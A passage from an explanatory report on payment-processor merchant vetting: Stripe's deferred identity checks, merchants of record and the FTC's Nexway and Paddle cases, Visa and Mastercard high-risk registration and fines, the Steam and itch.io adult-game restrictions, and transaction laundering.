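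- **At sign-up:** the last four digits of the representative's Social Security or taxpayer number.
- **At $600 of payments, or within 30 days of the first charge, whichever comes first:** Stripe verifies the business's tax number.
- **Above $500,000 of payments:** the last four digits of each US-resident owner's number, and the full nine if Stripe can't obtain them another way.

Representatives and owners who live abroad give a national identity number or a document at the same points. Stripe chose $600 to match federal tax-reporting thresholds. Congress raised those thresholds in 2025, so Stripe may have changed its figure since.

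A workshop company selling $20,000 of tickets a month would take 25 months to reach the $500,000 threshold. The companies built on Sacramento pupils' identities caused losses of about $20,000 each, so a check at $500,000 would probably have come too late for all of them. The delay matters more when an employee opens the account for an owner whom Stripe has not checked than when the owner is also the representative, because Stripe already has four digits of the representative's number.

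Stripe can also set separate limits for information that a merchant hasn't provided and information that Stripe hasn't verified. A merchant that enters a plausible but false number meets the requirement to provide one and can continue until the limit for unverified information takes effect.

Stripe can enforce a limit in several ways. It can turn off an account's charges and payouts separately. If it turns off only payouts, it holds the money from new sales. Turning off charges stops new sales, but customers can still dispute earlier ones. For some requirements, Stripe instead holds incoming payments in a settlement reserve. This doesn't by itself pause payouts, so the merchant may still be able to withdraw earlier earnings.

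### An account reaches its first threshold

Suppose Ana's company joins a booking site that uses Stripe Connect, and she mistypes one digit of its tax number. She sells one $100 ticket a day from 3 March, and the site pays out each sale two days later. Stripe's *Verification requirements for platforms with Custom accounts* gives an account 14 days to supply information after it crosses a volume threshold. (Custom accounts are ones whose sign-up process the platform builds itself.) On those terms, the account would develop like this:

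| Date | Event | Total sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Ana signs up, and the automatic checks let her start | $0 |
| 3 March | First sale | $100 |
| 8 March | Sales reach $600, and Stripe can't verify the tax number | $600 |
| 22 March | The 14 days end, and Stripe pauses payouts after that day's payment | $2,000 |
| 29 March | Ana uploads the tax authority's letter, and Stripe accepts it | $2,700 |

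By the evening of 22 March, Ana has received the money from 18 tickets, or $1,800 before fees. Over the next week, Stripe holds the $900 from the other nine, then releases it when it accepts the letter. If Stripe had paused charges too, she would also have lost seven sales worth $700. An honest merchant can therefore recover more easily when Stripe pauses only payouts, as long as she can pay her rent in the meantime.

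If Ana had sold only one ticket, she would not have reached $600, but the 30-day limit would have triggered the same check by 2 April.

When an account hasn't met Stripe's verification requirements, Stripe may stop its payments, its payouts or both. Stripe's page on Custom accounts refers to a pause in payouts or payments, while its *US verification requirements for platforms with Custom accounts* warns that both will stop. Under Stripe's *US verification requirements for platforms*, for changes that took effect in 2024, existing accounts had 14 days after the due date before they lost payouts, but new accounts couldn't take payments until they met the requirements. In Europe, where processors have their own legal duty to identify customers, Stripe pauses both charges and payouts until the account provides the missing information, according to its *Europe verification updates for connected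 accounts*.

### Is the extra risk worth taking?

Neither the $600 threshold nor the 14-day deadline limits how much a merchant can charge. Suppose a fraudster opens an account and charges $5,000 a day to stolen cards. He passes $600 on the first day. If the missing tax number were the only problem anyone noticed, he could charge about $70,000 before Stripe paused the account. Other controls may stop him sooner. Stripe can act immediately when it suspects fraud, and Mastercard requires limits that trigger a review.

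Deferring a check increases fraud losses only if the check would have caught the fraud. A fraudster with a complete stolen identity may pass the tax-number check whenever Stripe runs it, and so would a nominee. Asking for everything at sign-up would mainly stop fraudsters who invent details carelessly or give up when asked for documents. Stripe lists early detection of applicants who refuse to provide information among the advantages of up-front onboarding. But honest people also give up on long forms, and the facilitator can't easily tell them apart from fraudsters who do the same.

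Suppose that asking for everything at the start would drive away 100 honest sellers, each taking $2,000 a month, and stop five fraudsters. At the $1.06 per $100 from the first section, the payment companies would together earn about $25,400 a year from those honest sellers, before costs. Deferring the checks would pay in the first year only if the five extra fraudsters cost less than about $5,100 each. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a facilitator with thin margins can afford instant onboarding only if it keeps the loss from each fraud small.

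The facilitator also doesn't bear all of the harm. Even if it eventually repays everyone, cardholders have to notice and dispute the charges, and issuers have to handle the disputes. A facilitator that considers only its own profit will therefore tend to defer more checks than would be best for everybody. The sellers it admits also benefit, though, and some of them might otherwise have been unable to take cards.

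### How payout delay limits the loss

The facilitator loses money mainly when it has already paid the fraudster. If sales are steady, the amount it has paid out by the time it discovers the fraud is:

*Amount paid out = daily sales × (days until discovery − payout delay)*

If the delay is longer than the time until discovery, the amount is zero. For the fraudster charging $5,000 a day, the results are as follows:

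| Payout delay | Paid out if discovered after 10 days | Paid out if discovered after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | $40,000 | $140,000 |
| 7 days | $15,000 | $115,000 |
| 14 days | $0 | $80,000 |
| 30 days | $0 | $0 |

Even a short delay reduces the loss, but it prevents it entirely only if someone discovers the fraud before the first payout. Some cardholders spot a strange charge within hours, but others wait for their monthly statement and may never notice a small charge. In the Florida terminal fraud described earlier, the group moved or withdrew its money before the processors could discover the fraud. A longer delay would have left more of that money with the processors when the first disputes arrived.

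Honest merchants have to wait as long for their payouts as fraudulent ones. A facilitator can reduce this burden by imposing a long delay on new accounts and shortening it as they build up a record. It can also cap total payouts until it has completed the deferred checks. A cap of $5,000 limits what a fraudster who would fail those checks can take, however long he goes undetected. Ana, selling one ticket a day, would take 50 days to reach the cap, by which time she should have corrected her tax number.

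These measures work less well when customers pay long before delivery, as they do for Ana's courses. So even if the facilitator lets her start selling within minutes, it still needs to find out what she sells and when she delivers it.

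## Selling through a merchant of record

A small software company can take card payments without opening its own merchant account by selling through a merchant of record. The merchant of record holds the account and deals with the acquirer and the card networks, which may therefore know little about the software company.

### How the arrangement works

Suppose Ana records one of her workshops and offers the video as a $100 download through a reseller that acts as merchant of record. Legally, Ana sells the video to the reseller and the reseller sells it to the customer, though both sales usually happen at the same moment.

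1. Ana signs a contract that makes the reseller the seller. The French company Nexway used contracts naming it "the seller and merchant of record", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalties and Other Relief* (2023).
2. The customer pays on the reseller's checkout page. The reseller charges the card through its own merchant account, and its name appears on the card statement.
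3. The reseller works out any sales tax, collects it and pays it to the tax authority. Stripe's *Managed Payments* describes a service that does this in more than 80 countries.
4. The customer gets the video, normally from Ana's own site.
5. The reseller answers billing questions and handles disputes.
6. The reseller pays Ana what is left after its fee and any refunds.

At the Stripe prices given in the first section, Ana would receive $3.50 less from the sale than through an ordinary Stripe account. In return, she doesn't have to deal with foreign tax offices. She can also limit the service to particular countries or types of transaction, according to Stripe's *Merchant of record for SaaS*.

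If the video never arrives, the customer can claim a refund from the reseller, which may be able to recover the money from Ana. Paddle, a British merchant of record for software companies, made its suppliers promise to cover such claims, according to *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), a lawsuit by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law.

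### What the reseller checks

Paddle says it reviews a seller's web domain, business and identity before the seller can take payments, though individuals and sole traders skip the business check. Stripe added Managed Payments as a public preview in February, according to a Stripe change notice (2026). Sellers must meet the requirements for Managed Payments as well as Stripe's usual ones (Stripe, *Managed Payments eligibility*).

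| Check | Paddle | Stripe Managed Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Often a background match; otherwise an identity document, proof of address and sometimes a liveness test | Stripe's ordinary account checks |
| Company | Registration papers, and a list of owners that shows anyone above 25% | Stripe's ordinary account checks |
| Product | Review of the website and compliance with Paddle's acceptable-use policy | Eligibility review of the business and its products |
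| Payout account | A bank account to receive the seller's share | An account in the business's name |
| Goods excluded | Technical support sold by phone or through security pop-ups, among others | Anything other than digital products |

Paddle says the business check is often instant and that a manual review should take two to four business days. If Paddle can match a seller's details in the background, the seller doesn't have to upload anything.

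Paddle therefore does much of what a payment facilitator would do for Ana, but some checks are lost. The acquirer's merchant is now the reseller, so the acquirer has no reason to search MATCH for Ana, give her a merchant category code or track her disputes separately. She is also exempt from the volume limits that would eventually require her to sign with an acquirer. Morrison Foerster's *The FTC Gives the Merchant of Record Model a Paddling* explains that these gaps exist because the networks require processors and facilitators to screen merchants, but don't require merchants to screen anyone, since a merchant isn't supposed to have other sellers behind it. Stripe's own merchant of record service loses fewer checks because Stripe still applies its ordinary account checks.

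Ana still needs a bank account to receive her payout, so she has to pass a bank's identity check. But the bank may have identified her years earlier, and it probably knows nothing about the video.

### Telling a reseller from an unregistered facilitator

A company that collects card payments for other businesses can avoid the facilitator rules by calling itself the seller. The networks therefore look at what it does. In June 2020 Adyen, which was then processing some of Paddle's payments, told Paddle that Visa and the acquirer Wells Fargo had rejected its claim to be a reseller. They pointed out that the software companies fulfilled the orders and answered all product questions. The FTC later added further evidence:

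| Question | Sign of a genuine reseller | What the FTC alleges about Paddle |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the price and refund terms? | The reseller | The software company |
| Who markets and supports the product? | The reseller, at least in part | The software company |
| When does the reseller own it? | Before the customer buys | For a moment during the sale |
| What does it record as revenue? | The full price | Only its fee |
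| Who pays if the product is bad? | The reseller | The software company, under its promise to Paddle |

None of these signs is decisive on its own. An ordinary shop may leave technical support to the manufacturer, and a seller of downloads has no stock to buy in advance. Contract wording can also mislead. Nexway's contracts gave it the right to set prices and refund terms, but the government still accused it of laundering its clients' card charges.

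Paddle processed payments through registered facilitators, including Stripe and PayPal. If Paddle was itself a facilitator, this arrangement broke the rule against one facilitator working through another.

### Nexway

Tech Live Connect sold computer repairs by phone from India. Pop-ups displayed virus warnings and a phone number, and the person who answered sold callers unnecessary services for hundreds of dollars. From August 2016, Nexway put these charges through its own merchant accounts, keeping 7% of each new charge and 8% of each recurring one, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Nexway's contract with Adyen allowed it to sell only its own products.

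Between November 2016 and January 2017, customers charged back between 1.5% and 2.6% of Tech Live Connect's sales and cancelled more than a fifth. Visa put Nexway in a monitoring programme in December 2017. Nexway responded with a plan that described it as a computer software store and did not mention telemarketing. In February 2018, Adyen told Nexway to stop sending it Tech Live Connect's charges, and Nexway sent them through another processor, Ingenico. In November 2018, Nexway told Ingenico it had dropped Tech Live Connect, but it kept submitting the charges until February 2020.

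Technical-support clients like this one brought in a quarter of Nexway's business between 2016 and 2020, according to the FTC. Nexway settled in 2023 without admitting or denying the allegations. The judgment was for $16.5 million, but the defendants could not pay that much, so the court suspended most of it:

- Nexway and its subsidiaries paid $350,000.
- Asknet, an associated company, paid $150,000.
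- Nexway's chief executive, Victor Iezuitov, paid $100,000.
- Its chief strategy officer, Casey Potenzone, paid $50,000.

The $650,000 total is about 4% of the judgment. (A U.S. Department of Justice press release puts the judgment at $49.5 million, exactly three times the FTC's figure, probably because it adds up separate orders for the same harm.) PYMNTS's *FTC Sending $610,000 in Refunds to Tech Support Scam Victims* reports payments to 6,490 people, or about $94 each.

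### Paddle

Paddle served part of the same operation. From April 2017 to January 2019 it processed sales for PC Vark, a company that Tech Live Connect's operators had set up to sell bogus diagnostic software. The software cost between $60 and $118, and buyers had to activate it by calling a number that connected them to the call centre. Paddle handled only the software payments. The FTC puts these at more than $11 million in one part of its complaint and more than $12.5 million in another.

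PC Vark's chargeback rate was above 1%, then the networks' limit, in 16 of the 17 months from September 2017. Paddle's chief executive told the board in July 2018 that Paddle could "absorb the higher chargeback rate" because processors looked at all its sellers together. For example, a reseller might make 100,000 sales a month, with 3,000 from a seller whose chargeback rate is 7% and the rest from sellers averaging 0.4%. The reseller's combined rate would be about 0.6%, within the 1% limit, even though the one seller's rate is seven times that limit.

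Paddle also paid for alerts that warned it of a dispute before the network recorded a chargeback, so it could refund the customer first. The refunds helped those customers but hid the problem from the networks, and the FTC says Paddle didn't investigate the cause. When Paddle finally dropped PC Vark, it did not report the termination to the networks. It had already arranged to earn a fee for referring PC Vark to another processor.

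A second client, Reimage, worked in much the same way. Paddle processed more than $37 million for it and its affiliate Restoro between April 2020 and June 2023. In June 2020, after two months and more than half a million dollars of sales, Paddle was still asking Reimage to finish a five-minute identity check. Company records listed straw owners or directors in Cyprus and the Isle of Man, and the FTC says a basic search would have revealed this. Adyen closed Paddle's account that year over its poor screening, and Paddle found other processors. The FTC also accused Paddle of renewing software subscriptions without clearly telling customers that it would charge them again.

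Paddle settled in June 2025 for $5 million, also without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC (2025) said the money would add to the $26 million that Restoro and Reimage had already paid for refunds. Paddle replies that the case concerned two of its 6,000 clients, that it processed no payments for deceptive telemarketing and that the order largely describes what it already does. Counting clients understates the problem, because by 2022 Reimage was one of Paddle's five largest sellers. But Reimage didn't depend on merchants of record. State AG Report, describing a separate settlement, notes that Reimage also had accounts through the payment company Nuvei and its acquiring bank.

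### The screening duties

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set out Nexway's duties in its *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Monetary Judgment and Other Relief* (2023) and Paddle's in its *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025). Both orders single out high-risk clients, including telemarketers, sellers of technical support and companies already named in public fraud or consumer-protection cases.

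| Duty | Nexway | Paddle |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Technical support sold by telemarketing, pop-ups or false advertising | Technical support sold by telemarketing or pop-ups; clients it has reason to know are on MATCH; other payment providers |
| Screen before accepting | High-risk clients | All clients, with extra checks on high-risk ones |
| Learn the names of | Principals, controllers and majority owners | The same |
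| Investigate when, in two of the past six months | A high-risk client has a chargeback rate above 1% and more than 40 chargebacks | Any client has a rate above 0.9% and more than 75 chargebacks |
| Then | Suspend processing at once, and close the account within 60 days unless strong evidence clears the client | Close the account within 90 days unless strong evidence clears the client |
| Test high-risk clients | Monthly test calls | Quarterly test purchases |
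| Report to processors | No regular client list | A quarterly list of clients to each facilitator that handles their payments |

Paddle must also test technical-support software on a clean computer to see whether it reports viruses that aren't there. Such a test could have exposed PC Vark and Reimage even if every name on their applications had been genuine.

The ownership duty in the orders is weaker than the 25% test many processors use. In the earlier example, that test covered Ana, Ben and Carla, but none is a majority owner, so a reseller following only the orders might record just whoever ran the company. Both orders also define a "person" to include a company, and neither expressly requires the reseller to identify the people behind a corporate owner.

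### When the reseller doesn't pay

The supplier takes a risk too, because the reseller receives the customers' money first. Digital River, a Minnesota company that had sold software online since the 1990s, stopped paying many of its suppliers in 2024 and began to shut down early in 2025.

Suppose Ana sells $20,000 of videos a month through a reseller that pays on the 15th of the following month. If a payment doesn't arrive, the reseller owes her about $30,000 before fees, for all of last month's sales and half of this month's. If she waits for the next payment date, the debt reaches $50,000. Her customers have their videos and no reason to dispute the charges, so if the reseller became insolvent, she would probably have to claim alongside its other creditors, unless the contract or local law kept her money separate.

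Ana would be somewhat safer with a payment facilitator, because a Mastercard rule reserves merchants' money for the merchants. When she sells through a merchant of record, the reseller is the merchant, so on a plain reading the rule protects the reseller and not her.

Other suppliers using the same reseller can also put a supplier's sales at risk. In October 2018 Paddle's chief executive warned the board that if Visa or Mastercard banned the company over chargebacks, Paddle could not simply move to another processor. Honest sellers would have lost their card sales along with PC Vark. A supplier with subscribers would find it especially hard to leave quickly if the reseller held the subscribers' card details, as Paddle did for Reimage's customers.

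### Does anyone still need to find a human?

Selling through a merchant of record mostly changes who asks for an identified human. Paddle now says it verifies a seller's identity before the seller can take payments, even if the seller joins through another company's platform. A business run by software would still need a person's identity to take payments, though a nominee's would be enough.

The reseller gives customers and regulators someone to pursue when they cannot pursue the supplier. Nexway's executives had to pay personally, and Paddle's $5 million went towards refunds for another company's victims. A reseller that expects to pay for its suppliers' conduct has a strong reason to find out who they are. But that threat alone was not enough for Nexway and Paddle, which earned fees from the suspect sales for years before they paid anything.

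Selling through a merchant of record makes it easier for the people behind a bad supplier to start again. The quarterly list that Paddle must send to facilitators gives each client's name, websites, type of product and main place of business, but not its owners. A facilitator could therefore block a named company and still miss the next one its owners set up. PC Vark's operators had at least ten accounts at Paddle under various names. Paddle could link these accounts because they shared a representative or contact details, but the processors behind Paddle saw only Paddle's own accounts.

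## High-risk categories and registration

If Ana ran an online casino or sold cigarettes by mail, she would have to pass her processor's checks, and her acquirer would also have to register her with Visa and Mastercard before she took a payment. The registration requirement depends on what she sells, which the acquirer records as a merchant category code.

### How a merchant gets its category code

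Visa's *Merchant Data Standards Manual* (2025) tells acquirers to choose the four-digit code that best describes the merchant's main business, measured by annual sales. A shop that sells books, stationery and some music gets the book shop code, 5942, if books bring in the most money. The "miscellaneous" codes are only for businesses that fit no other code. A payment facilitator must choose a code for each sponsored merchant.

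Some codes describe how a business sells. A company that sells by catalogue or telemarketing must use a direct marketing code, whatever it sells. A merchant that takes bets online must use the gambling code, 7995, for all its online payments, even if gambling is a sideline. A merchant with one high-risk line of business must give that line its own code and use another for the rest.

The issuer sees the merchant's category code with each payment. Visa notes that some cards offer rewards for purchases in certain categories, while others block certain categories. The code can also change the interchange fee. In Brazil, Mastercard requires acquirers to repay issuers for interchange lost because of a wrong code. A merchant whose category has higher interchange fees or is blocked by some cards therefore has a reason to want a different code, and some merchants use a false code to hide the nature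 of their business.

Whether a merchant must register depends on more than its category code. Code 4816 covers ordinary network services as well as "cyberlockers", but only the cyberlockers have to register. These are file-sharing sites that may, for example, pay people to upload popular files.

### Three meanings of "high risk"

Processors use "high risk" for three problems. The first is legal risk, since a sale may be lawful in one place and a crime in another, as with gambling or prescription drugs. The second is the risk of chargebacks. Airlines are high-risk in this sense, and so are Ana's workshops, because she owes customers $200,000 in courses at any given time. Neither Visa nor Mastercard requires registration for either business. The third is risk to the card network's brand. Visa or Mastercard may not want its name attached to a sale, even if the sale is legal and the customer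 is satisfied.

Financial risk, legal risk and card network objections need different remedies. A processor can hold a reserve to repay an airline's passengers, but a reserve doesn't make an unlicensed casino legal. A gambling licence doesn't show that the casino can pay its debts. Neither a reserve nor a licence resolves a network's objection to the product itself. An adult subscription site can present all three problems, so it can't tell from a "high-risk" rejection what it needs to fix.

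Visa now uses the term "high integrity risk" for merchants it used to call "high-brand risk" (LegitScript, 2023). Visa (2023) defines these as legal types of business that, without proper controls, are more likely to process illegal sales. The new name emphasizes the law, whereas Mastercard's rules still explicitly mention damage to its brand.

### What each network requires

Mastercard runs the Specialty Merchant Registration Program, and Visa runs the Visa Integrity Risk Program, which has three tiers. Tier 1 covers businesses where illegal activity could seriously harm people's health or safety. Tier 2 covers those where it could cause financial harm, and Tier 3 mainly covers those prone to deceptive marketing or regulatory breaches.

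| Business | Mastercard's codes | Main extra evidence Mastercard wants | Visa's tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online adult content | 5967, 7841 | Age and identity checks on uploaders, consent from everyone shown, review before publication | 1 |
| Online gambling | 7801, 7802, 7995 | A licence for each jurisdiction | 1 |
| Online pharmacies | 5122, 5912 | Proof of legality, renewed yearly | 1 |
| Online dating and escort services | Not on the list | None | 1 |
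| Cryptocurrency | 6051 | Any licence required, and proof of legality, renewed yearly | 2 |
| Cyberlockers | 4816 | Proof of legality, renewed yearly | 2 |
| Games of skill | 7994 | A licence and outside certification | 2 |
| High-risk securities, such as binary options | 6211 | Any licence required, legal opinions and outside certification | 3 |
| Online tobacco | 5993 | Proof of legality, renewed yearly | 3 |
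| Subscriptions to physical goods | 5968 | Proof of legality | 3 |
| Outbound telemarketing | Not on the list | None | 3 |
| Government lotteries | 7800 in the US, 9406 elsewhere | In the US, a legal opinion and outside certification | Not listed separately |
| Recreational cannabis in Canada | Usually 5912 | A provincial licence | Not listed |

For every registration, Mastercard asks for the merchant's web addresses, a detailed description of its products, its refund policy and its procedures for handling payments. It also asks for the principal owners' names, addresses, tax numbers and previous business relationships. An officer of the acquirer must certify that the information is accurate after "a diligent and good faith investigation".

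The acquirer also affirms that the merchant operates only where the acquirer has confirmed that the activity is legal. How it proves this depends on the category:

- **Licences.** A US online casino must supply a licence that expressly authorises its gambling. If a seller of high-risk securities can't renew a licence, the acquirer must stop processing those sales.
- **Legal opinions.** The acquirer of a high-risk securities firm needs an opinion from a reputable law firm in each country where the firm trades or offers trading, so ten countries mean ten opinions. A US sweepstakes operator needs a lawyer's view on whether its sweepstakes is really gambling.
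- **Outside certification.** For US gambling, an independent company must certify that the merchant's age and location checks work. Mastercard won't accept a certificate from the merchant or the acquirer.
- **Yearly reconfirmation.** For pharmacies, tobacco sellers, cyberlockers and cryptocurrency firms, the acquirer must confirm at least every 12 months that the business still complies with the law.

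US gambling, lottery and skill-game merchants can't start accepting Mastercard payments until Mastercard approves their registration. This requirement comes from the February 2025 edition of Mastercard's rules. Mastercard has since announced revised standards for the registration programme, so an acquirer should check the current text.

Before an acquirer signs any high-risk merchant, it must apply to Visa, pass a financial review and have enough capital for the tier it wants. For Tiers 1 and 2, Visa also assesses the acquirer's controls. Approval for Tier 2 covers Tier 3, but each Tier 1 category needs separate approval, so an acquirer that handles adult sites must apply again before it takes on dating services.

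The acquirer then registers each merchant and certifies every year that it follows Visa's rules. Visa does not require registration for pharmacies that hold certain accreditations. Outside the US, its high-risk rules for pharmacies and tobacco sellers apply only to those that sell across borders.

### What registration costs

In 2026 Mastercard doubled its yearly fee for each registered specialty merchant to $1,000. It also introduced a $50,000 yearly licence for the acquirer and a charge of 2 cents plus 10 basis points on each sale, according to its *New and Updated Specialty Merchant Registration Program Fees* (2025). An acquirer that doesn't want the licence must drop all its specialty merchants.

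Processors disagree about when the charges on sales began in the US. PayPal's *Fall 2026 Release* gives 3 June, the date in Mastercard's bulletin. TabaPay's *New Mastercard Specialty Merchant Fees* gives 24 July for most categories, and Fiserv's *Card Brand Updates* gives October. PayPal says the European charges began on 28 September, with exceptions for some gambling, pharmacies and lotteries.

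TabaPay says the charges don't apply when a customer loads a wallet and spends the balance later. An online casino that takes deposits therefore avoids them, but a site that sells lottery tickets directly to cardholders pays them.

Visa's registration fee is $950 a year for each merchant, according to The Green Sheet (2023), though G2 Risk Solutions' *Visa Integrity Risk Program* gives $900. Visa added a separate Integrity Risk Fee in April 2024.

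Skipping registration can cost far more. Mastercard may charge the acquirer up to $10,000 for each unregistered merchant. If the acquirer still hasn't registered the merchant ten days after a warning, it owes another $5,000 a month for up to three months and then $25,000 a month. G2 Risk Solutions puts Visa's fines at up to $100,000 a month for an acquirer without approval and $2,000 for each unregistered merchant.

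### Registering a subscription box

Suppose Ana's company starts selling a monthly box of workshop materials. Customers pay $5 for a sample box and then $40 a month until they cancel. This is negative option billing, in which the customer's silence counts as agreement to the next charge.

1. **The code.** The acquirer assigns code 5968 to the boxes. The workshops keep their own code.
2. **Permission.** The acquirer checks that it holds Mastercard's high-risk licence and Visa's approval for Tier 3. If it lacks either, it must apply or turn the boxes away.
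3. **The file.** Ana supplies her tax number, her web addresses, her refund policy and the wording that customers see before they pay. If an outside firm runs her billing and can see card data, the acquirer registers that firm too.
4. **The law.** The acquirer verifies that the subscription is legal wherever Ana sells it. A lawyer's opinion is one way to do this, but Mastercard doesn't insist on one.
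5. **The sales page.** The acquirer tests the sign-up and cancellation process. Mastercard's *Revised Standards for Merchants Utilizing a Subscription/Recurring Payments Model* (2022) requires an online way to cancel or clear online instructions. Mastercard's *Increasing Transparency for Recurring Transactions* (2022) adds that the customer must opt in after the free trial and that the card statement must show the seller's web address.
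6. **Registration.** An officer of the acquirer certifies the file and registers Ana with both networks. She can then take her first payment.
7. **Afterwards.** Ana must watch for repeated attempts on the same card, and the acquirer must renew its certification to Visa each year.

She might still face these requirements if she dropped the $5 sample. Mastercard treated free trials as the main concern in its 2022 presentation, but its 2025 rules say only that a subscription "may" begin with a trial. A cautious acquirer would register her either way. If she sold video subscriptions instead, she would not need to register in this Mastercard category, which covers only physical products.

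If Ana sells 1,000 boxes a month, half on Mastercard and half on Visa, her yearly sales are $480,000. Mastercard's fees come to $1,360, and Visa's registration fee brings the total to $2,310, or about 0.5% of sales. If she sells only 50 boxes a month, the total is still $1,968, or 8.2% of sales. If an acquirer passes these fees on, they could make a small subscription business unprofitable even without any disputes.

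### BRAM: illegal and brand-damaging sales

Registration doesn't protect a merchant that later sells something the network forbids. Mastercard investigates such sales through its Business Risk Assessment and Mitigation (BRAM) program. The rules this program enforces ban anything illegal and anything that "in the opinion of the Corporation" may damage Mastercard's reputation.

A case can begin with a tip from the police, a copyright owner, an industry group or a cardholder. If Mastercard finds a violation, it notifies the acquirer, which has five business days to answer, or two if a government body raised the matter. The acquirer must send the merchant's application and contract, the results of its MATCH search, monthly sales figures and a plan to fix the problem.

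The standard fine is $200,000 for each merchant. If the acquirer can prove that the sales began less than 80 days before Mastercard's notice, the fine is $2,500 a day, so 30 days of forbidden sales cost $75,000. Mastercard may reduce the fine according to who found the sales and how quickly they stopped:

| What happened | Fine with an approved monitoring service | Fine without one |
|---|---|---|
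| The acquirer found and stopped the sales before Mastercard noticed | $0 | $0 |
| Mastercard found them, and they stopped within two business days | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Mastercard found them, and they continued for longer | $200,000 | $200,000 |

Mastercard can also take the merchant's sales into account, but the fine is still large compared with what payment companies earn from most merchants. At the rate of $1.06 per $100 of sales given in the first section, the companies together would need almost $19 million of sales to earn $200,000. In parts of Europe, Mastercard can also raise an acquirer's licence fee by 40% to 100% if the acquirer exceeds certain compliance thresholds, according to G2 Risk Solutions' *Mastercard Introduces New Risk-Based License Fee in Europe*.

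The two-day limit gives an acquirer a strong reason to stop the sales before hearing the merchant's side. Where a rule depends on Mastercard's opinion, the acquirer also has a reason to refuse products that Mastercard might well have allowed.

### Why specialist acquirers exist

Some of the cost of accepting high-risk merchants is fixed. Mastercard's $50,000 licence comes to $10,000 per merchant when spread over five merchants, but $100 when spread over 500. The Green Sheet similarly said that Visa's fees for acquirers made it impractical to take on a very small number of high-risk merchants. A mainstream acquirer can refuse these merchants, which leaves the business to companies that have already paid for the approvals and reviewers.

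Specialist processors also choose which high-risk categories they accept. CCBill lists all of Visa's tiers in *Visa Integrity Risk Program (VIRP)* but warns that it doesn't support every business in them. Segpay, which serves adult sites, says registration has been standard practice in that industry since 2005. Helcim's *Fees for high-risk merchants* lists registration fees only for pharmacies and tobacco sellers.

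Specialists generally quote each merchant a price, usually well above Stripe's standard 2.9% plus 30 cents. Registration, licensing and fines account for part of the difference. For an adult site with sales of $20,000 a month at an acquirer with 100 such merchants, registration with both networks costs $1,950 a year, and the site's share of the Mastercard licence is $500. If one merchant in 100 brings a $150,000 fine each year, a figure invented for this example, that adds $1,500. These costs total about 1.6% of the site's sales, before any chargebacks, staff or profit. A specialist may also want a reserve.

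A processor that accepts high-risk merchants will also want evidence that an ordinary processor rarely requests, such as licences, lawyers' opinions, or records of how the site checks the people in its videos. Mastercard can demand a login to the members' area of an adult site for up to seven days, so a careful acquirer will inspect that area before Mastercard does.

### Steam and itch.io

In July 2025 two online game stores restricted their adult games and said that payment companies had left them little choice. Campaigners had started the pressure, whereas in some earlier disputes over lawful industries it came from a government. Collective Shout, an Australian group that opposes the sexualisation of women and girls, published an open letter asking Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others to stop processing payments for sites that hosted games about rape, incest and child sexual abuse. The group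 said it went to the payment companies because Steam, one of the two stores, had ignored its complaints.

Valve, which runs Steam, then banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks, and removed many games. Itch.io, a smaller store popular with independent developers, hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them. About a week later it began listing the free ones again. Collective Shout said it had objected to particular kinds of game and had not asked itch.io to hide everything.

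On 1 August Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions on game stores. It said it allowed all lawful purchases but expected merchants to prevent unlawful ones. Visa likewise said it did not judge legal purchases.

Valve gave a different account, saying that Mastercard had refused to deal with it directly and had spoken to the processors and their banks instead. Valve said it had told the processors that it tried to sell only legal games, but they rejected this as insufficient, citing the risk to Mastercard's brand and Rule 5.12.7, one of the two rules that BRAM enforces. Valve also said that one of PayPal's acquiring banks had stopped handling Steam payments, which left customers unable to use PayPal in many currencies. According to itch.io, Stripe blamed its banking partners for its refusal to support sexually explicit content.

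These accounts can all be true. Mastercard's rule can keep a game off sale even if Mastercard never looks at the game, because a bank facing a $200,000 fine will look at it and refuse it if in doubt. Mastercard wrote the rule, kept the right to interpret it and set the fine, so its statement is a weak defence. Without seeing what Mastercard told the banks, it is harder to judge whether it also prompted them to act in this case.

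Registering as adult merchants would have been an awkward solution for the stores. Visa would have required a separate code for the adult games, and Mastercard's conditions for adult sites are written largely for films of real people, with checks on age and consent that cannot be applied to drawn characters. Rule 5.12.7 would also have remained in force, so a bank could still have refused a legal game because it feared Mastercard might object.

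## Detecting front websites and transaction laundering

Transaction laundering is when a seller runs its sales through an account that a processor approved for another business, because the seller can't get a merchant account or doesn't want to pay for registration. Nexway processed a telemarketer's charges this way, and CardReady used paid signers. Much of the processor's earlier work then doesn't apply to the actual seller, because the category code, reserve and registration are for the approved business.

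### Fronts, hijacked accounts and extra websites

A deliberate front is a company and website set up to obtain a merchant account. The site may offer dog food or face cream, but the payments come from a different business's sales. The owner listed on the application is often a nominee, who passes the identity checks.

Mastercard describes fraudsters who take over a legitimate merchant's account. They get the login through phishing, data breaches or reused passwords, then change the bank details and intercept customers' payments. If this happened to Ana's workshop company, her application would still be accurate, so checking it again would not reveal the takeover. The reviewer has to look for recent changes, such as a new payout account followed by a jump in sales. Mastercard requires acquirers to compare each merchant's daily sales with its average over at least 90 days, which should expose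 a large jump.

A genuine merchant can also add a website that the processor never approved. Suppose Ana starts selling slimming pills from a second site and processes the payments through her workshop account. The workshops are real and her customers may get the pills they ordered, but nobody has checked whether the pills are legal or need registration.

A processor should close a front's account but help the owner of a hijacked account recover it. Ana may only need to declare her second site and get it approved, if the processor accepts that kind of business.

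### The ban on factoring

In ordinary commerce, factoring means selling unpaid invoices to a finance company, which is legal. In card payments it means transaction laundering, which US regulators also call credit card laundering. Section 310.3(c) of the eCFR's *Telemarketing Sales Rule* (2010) bans three forms of it:

1. A merchant submits a card payment for a telemarketing sale that was not between that merchant and the cardholder.
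2. Somebody else gets a merchant, or a merchant's employee or agent, to submit such a payment.
3. Somebody gains access to the card system through a relationship with a merchant, when neither the merchant's agreement nor the card system authorises it.

The first two bans apply even if the goods are genuine and the customer is happy. The rule exempts whatever the card system expressly permits, so a registered payment facilitator may submit other companies' sales.

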